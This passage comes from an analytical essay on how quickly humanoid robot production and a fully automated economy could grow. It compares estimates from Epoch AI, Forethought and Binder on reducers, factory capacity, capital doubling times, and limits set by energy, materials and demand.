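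A factory could therefore reserve the general model for setting up machines and handling exceptions. A program the model writes can run many times without calling the model again. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked with a four-legged robot without human help and was about 20 times as fast as the quickest human team on the tasks that people had completed. The human teams were Anthropic employees without robotics expertise, so professional engineers would have been stronger competition. Less than a year earlier, an older Claude model had failed at the preliminary step of connecting to the robot.

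Cost also favours this division of labour. On a benchmark that uses physical robots, Playground reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $115 and 30 minutes per completed task. If a robot takes $N$ steps to build and the factory refers a share $u$ of them to a general model at a price $g$ each, the cost per robot is

$$N\,u\,g.$$

If building a robot takes 200 steps, using the general model for all of them at $115 per step would cost $23,000 and take 100 hours. Using it for one step in 1,000 would add an average of $23 and six minutes per robot. Playground calculates that the price could fall to about $12 per step within a year if progress continues at its pace since September. That is a long extrapolation from three months of results. Even at that price, a robot built entirely by the general model would cost $2,400 in computing, so the factory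 would still have good reason to use simpler controllers for the repetitive steps.

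## How fast could robot production grow if robots did the work?

If demand for humanoids took off soon, factories run by people could probably make a few million of them a year by the end of 2030. Several calculations suggest that the number of robots could double roughly every year if machines did all the work, from mining to final assembly. These calculations don't predict when, or whether, full automation will happen.

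### Growth with people doing the work

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière of the research institute Epoch AI estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
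| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest but the least reliable. It started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière consider much more speculative than their other projections.

Newer figures show continued growth. UBTECH alone sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, about as many as the world made in 2025 on this estimate, although most of UBTECH's were small and the two counts may define a humanoid differently. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before and above its forecast of 575,000. The number in use rose by only 9%, to 5 million, because nearly a third of the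 new robots replaced old ones.

Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up manufacturing. American fighter output grew 1.25-fold a year before its Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the yearly multiple rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the same factors gives growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to seven months, close to Denain and Rivière's own range of five to eight months.

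The comparison could overestimate or underestimate how fast robot production would grow. Robots that could do most manual work would attract far more money than tanks did, but governments might not order car plants to make them. Money also doesn't remove every delay. American synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year in wartime, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years.

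### Factories and reducers

Output can't rise far above the current trend until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for urgent projects in China. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

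Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space humanoids would need from a plant owned by the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. If the plant reaches 60% of that target, making 10 million humanoids a year at the same output per square foot would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Judging by battery and car plants, Denain and Rivière expect these factories to employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. At Agility's planned staffing of 500, the same floor space would need nearly 800,000 people, so their estimate assumes that large plants would use labour much more efficiently.

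Reducers are the component closest to limiting production. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000\ \text{humanoids a year}.$$

The supply of cycloidal reducers sets the same limit of 500,000 humanoids a year, since 2 million reducers are available annually and each robot needs four. There are enough strain wave gears for a million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the output of 2025, but it assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world. Tesla's planned million robots a year would need twice the present supply of planetary reducers if each Optimus used six. Optimus's hands, with roughly 50 actuators each, could make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière estimate that the number of reducers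 per robot could triple or more if much of the industry adopted hands this complex.

Reducer makers can expand because their work requires micrometre precision but not clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The wartime comparisons alone gave 10 to 30 million, but much of 2028 would be spent building factories. All these figures assume that people do the work.

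### Dividing capital by output

If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how fast capital, meaning buildings and equipment, could reproduce itself. In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long this would take by dividing the value of a factory's capital by its annual value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, which suggests that manufacturing could reproduce its capital in about two years.

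Both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a table in the Federal Reserve's online database, puts value added in 2022 at $2.67 trillion. According to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official statistics, makers of non-durable goods such as food, fuel and chemicals held $2.8 trillion of capital that year. Seven durable-goods industries held another $1.5 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is plausible for manufacturing as a whole. The ratio is still about two years because both figures have the same unit error.

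Simple division assumes that the new machines stand idle until the whole copy is finished. If each one starts work immediately, growth compounds. With capital $K$ and value added $Y$, all of it reinvested, the growth rate is $Y/K$ and the doubling time is

$$T = \ln 2 \times \frac{K}{Y} = 0.693 \times 2.02 \approx 1.4\ \text{years}.$$

Wear and tear slows growth. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate falls from 0.49 to 0.41 a year and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

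Bought-in materials lengthen the doubling time further. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* puts US manufacturing's gross output at $7.4 trillion a year, of which $2.9 trillion was value added. The rest was the value of inputs that manufacturers bought from one another and from mines, power companies and other outside suppliers. Machines that copied the whole industry would also have to copy the outside suppliers' capital. If including these suppliers raised capital by $4 trillion and value added by $1 trillion, figures chosen only for illustration, the doubling time would be about 2.2 years.

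The ratio also counts goods such as breakfast cereal as if factories could produce machine tools of equal value instead. More than half of the capital in US manufacturing belongs to non-durable industries, which make few machines.

Davidson and Hadshar nevertheless shorten their estimate from two years to one year or less. They suppose that capable AI could run factories well enough to cut the time by a factor of two to four. They also expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh the labour costs left out of the ratio. These adjustments are judgements, and the note isn't entirely consistent about the result. In the main text they suggest that the first doublings would take about a year, but they end an appendix with "a few years". For comparison, they say that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years.

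### How soon a robot pays for itself

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They suppose that a robot would do six times as much work, because it runs day and night and matches the most productive people, so its labour would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in

$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000}\ \text{years} = 5\ \text{months}.$$

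They think a doubling time of five months is too short, because today's price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A company that normally spreads the cost of a building over ten years would have to pay the full cost at once to double production in one year. Putting up factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. Because these costs matter much less at a doubling time of about two years, they raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

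Binder calculates an even shorter payback time of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock. Yet Binder's calculation for the whole economy also gives a doubling time of about a year. A cheap robot can pay for itself quickly while the factories, power stations and steelworks needed to make it take much longer to copy.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Judging from other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate took three such doublings to double, and the first lasted a year, each later doubling would be shorter than the last and the number of robots would become infinite in less than five years. That is impossible, so the pattern has to break down at some point. They suggest that the fastest possible doubling time is days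 or weeks, because fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

### Tracing what every industry needs

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. This approach avoids treating all output as interchangeable.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and each machine takes a tonne of steel. To build 100 machines a year, it needs 60 machines in the machine shop and 90 in the steelworks. If a tenth of these 150 machines wear out each year, 15 of the 100 new ones are replacements and 85 add to the stock. The growth rate and doubling time are

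$$g = \frac{85}{150} \approx 0.57\ \text{a year}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx 1.2\ \text{years}.$$

The machine shop's 60 machines make 100 new ones a year. Three of every five new machines have to go to the steelworks, or the shop would run out of steel. If all of them could stay in the shop, the number of machines there could double in five months.

With more industries, the same accounting becomes

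$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx,$$

where $x$ lists each industry's yearly output. The terms on the right cover the goods that industries use up ($A$), replacements for worn-out capital ($D$), and the capital they need in order to grow ($B$). A computer finds the growth rate and the mix of industries that balance the equation.

Binder used the 402-industry US tables for 2017. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of those industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. It assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers, and otherwise keeps 2017 production methods. The table gives the doubling time in years as Binder adds each complication to the earlier ones.

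| What the calculation includes | Factories keep present hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Delays matter more when growth is fast, because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could otherwise have been used to produce more machines. In the machines-and-steel economy, a half-year wait before each new machine starts work raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.5 years. Binder's table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

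Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% of this economy's output, compared with nearly 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years in factories running day and night, and from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present hours. Binder argues that such a rise would not affect growth significantly, but this slowdown is substantial, even though growth would still be extraordinarily fast. The higher-cost case is relevant because UBTECH's Walker S2 works at half a person's pace at best.

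Data from other countries give similar results. With free labour, the doubling time is 1.8 years in Germany and 1.0 in France, and averages 1.3 years across 16 countries, excluding two with unreliable data. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change to suit an economy without workers, and Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder describes this estimate as the sum of many separate effects, which makes it less certain.

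### The first doubling would be slower

No country has the mix of industries that this growth requires. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output, compared with 17% in the economy that would grow fastest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the United States could change its mix without cutting anyone's consumption.

Output of machinery and metals could double in months because those industries start so small. Energy would be slowest, because it is already a large industry and power stations take a lot of capital. Even with factories running day and night and no construction delays, energy output would take 2.4 years to double. Binder expects it to take four to five years with delays and realistic rates of saving. The next doubling would take about half as long, since the economy would by then have shifted towards heavy industry.

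The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year. Binder considers this broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030. The comparison is loose because Binder counts robots in use, starting from full automation, while Denain and Rivière count yearly production after a surge in demand. Still, it suggests that robot production could roughly keep up with the rest of a fully automated economy.

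### Does automation have to be complete?

The most basic objection is that none of this shows full automation will happen. The introduction to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, says the analyses show rapid growth is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely accepts this. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and concedes that they may be right.

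The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over ten years. Binder replies that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level. The two results are compatible because Acemoglu estimated the effect of automating some tasks, while Binder estimated the effect of automating all of them.

Economists also study the cases in between. Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation contributed to US growth over 70 years, then used the results to simulate a future in which AI gradually automates the production of goods and ideas. Their model includes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plentiful things can make up for scarce ones.

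Growth in output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose machines increase the output of 95% of tasks a hundredfold, while the other 5% stay as they are. In a standard formula, total output rises 79-fold if the elasticity is 1 and 17-fold if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, so that production needs every task in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise at all.

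Binder's tables use fixed proportions, so a task that machines couldn't do would eventually stop growth. Binder allows for 20-fold growth if people keep one task in 20, but this depends on all the displaced workers being able to do that task. If only a tenth could, production could grow at most 2.9-fold.

### Permits, energy, materials and customers

Governments could refuse permission for new mines, factories and power lines. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not to stop it, because construction would move to places that allowed it and those places would pull ahead. A small start might be enough, because in a simplified model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investing 13% of national output in automated industry each year doubles total output in about five years, and investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. However, a small permissive country would need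 to import machine tools and chips, and other governments could block their export.

Energy is a more concrete limit. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the electricity, factories running day and night would take 1.5 years to double instead of 0.9. One reader comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agrees and adds that batteries can be expensive, so solar power could slow growth more than estimated.

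Most metals seem less likely to stop growth. Iron is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in many motors and cables if designers accept bulkier parts. Magnets are a bigger problem for robots. Dysprosium helps the strongest magnets withstand heat, and Binder estimates that mining it would take seven times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times the present size. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors would have to be larger or weaker.

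Chips might be harder to scale up than the tables suggest. One commenter argued that they could become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital required, but admitted that the data might not show a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

The same weakness applies to reducers, because the tables measure output in dollars and a shortage of one type of gearbox doesn't show up in the total for machinery. Denain and Rivière's component counts are more useful for identifying which part will run short next year. Binder's method gives a better estimate of how fast industry could grow once companies had time to expand every part of the supply chain.

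Demand could also run out. Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that countries might keep building for an arms race, or that automated factories could keep expanding without any consumers. Ordinary demand would still last for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But people would need money to buy those goods, and an economy without jobs would have to provide it other than through wages.

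### Where robot labour would help first

Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to become important only after companies have deployed many capable robots. Some parts of production could benefit much earlier than others.

Loading machine tools is probably the first job robots would take over, because FANUC's robots already do it. Suppose reducer factories run their gear-cutting machines 80 hours a week. If robots loaded them for another 70 hours, the same machines would make nearly twice as many reducers, enough to raise the limit from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 940,000. The gain would be smaller if many of these factories already run at night. The factories would need more steel and cutting tools, but they wouldn't need new buildings or robots with dexterous hands.

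Robots building robots would be most visible in final assembly, but they would save little money there. If 120,000 people assembled 10 million humanoids a year, each robot would take about 24 hours of work. At $30 an hour, that labor would cost $720, or 2.4% of the price of a $30,000 robot. Robots would help more where factories couldn't hire enough people. Replacing all 120,000 workers one for one would take less than five days' output, if the robots could thread cables and seat connectors as well as people do.

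Automating construction offers larger gains but would probably come later. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months, instead of the usual one to two years. But a building site changes every day and its ground is rarely flat, so a robot that works well beside a machine tool may be of little use there.
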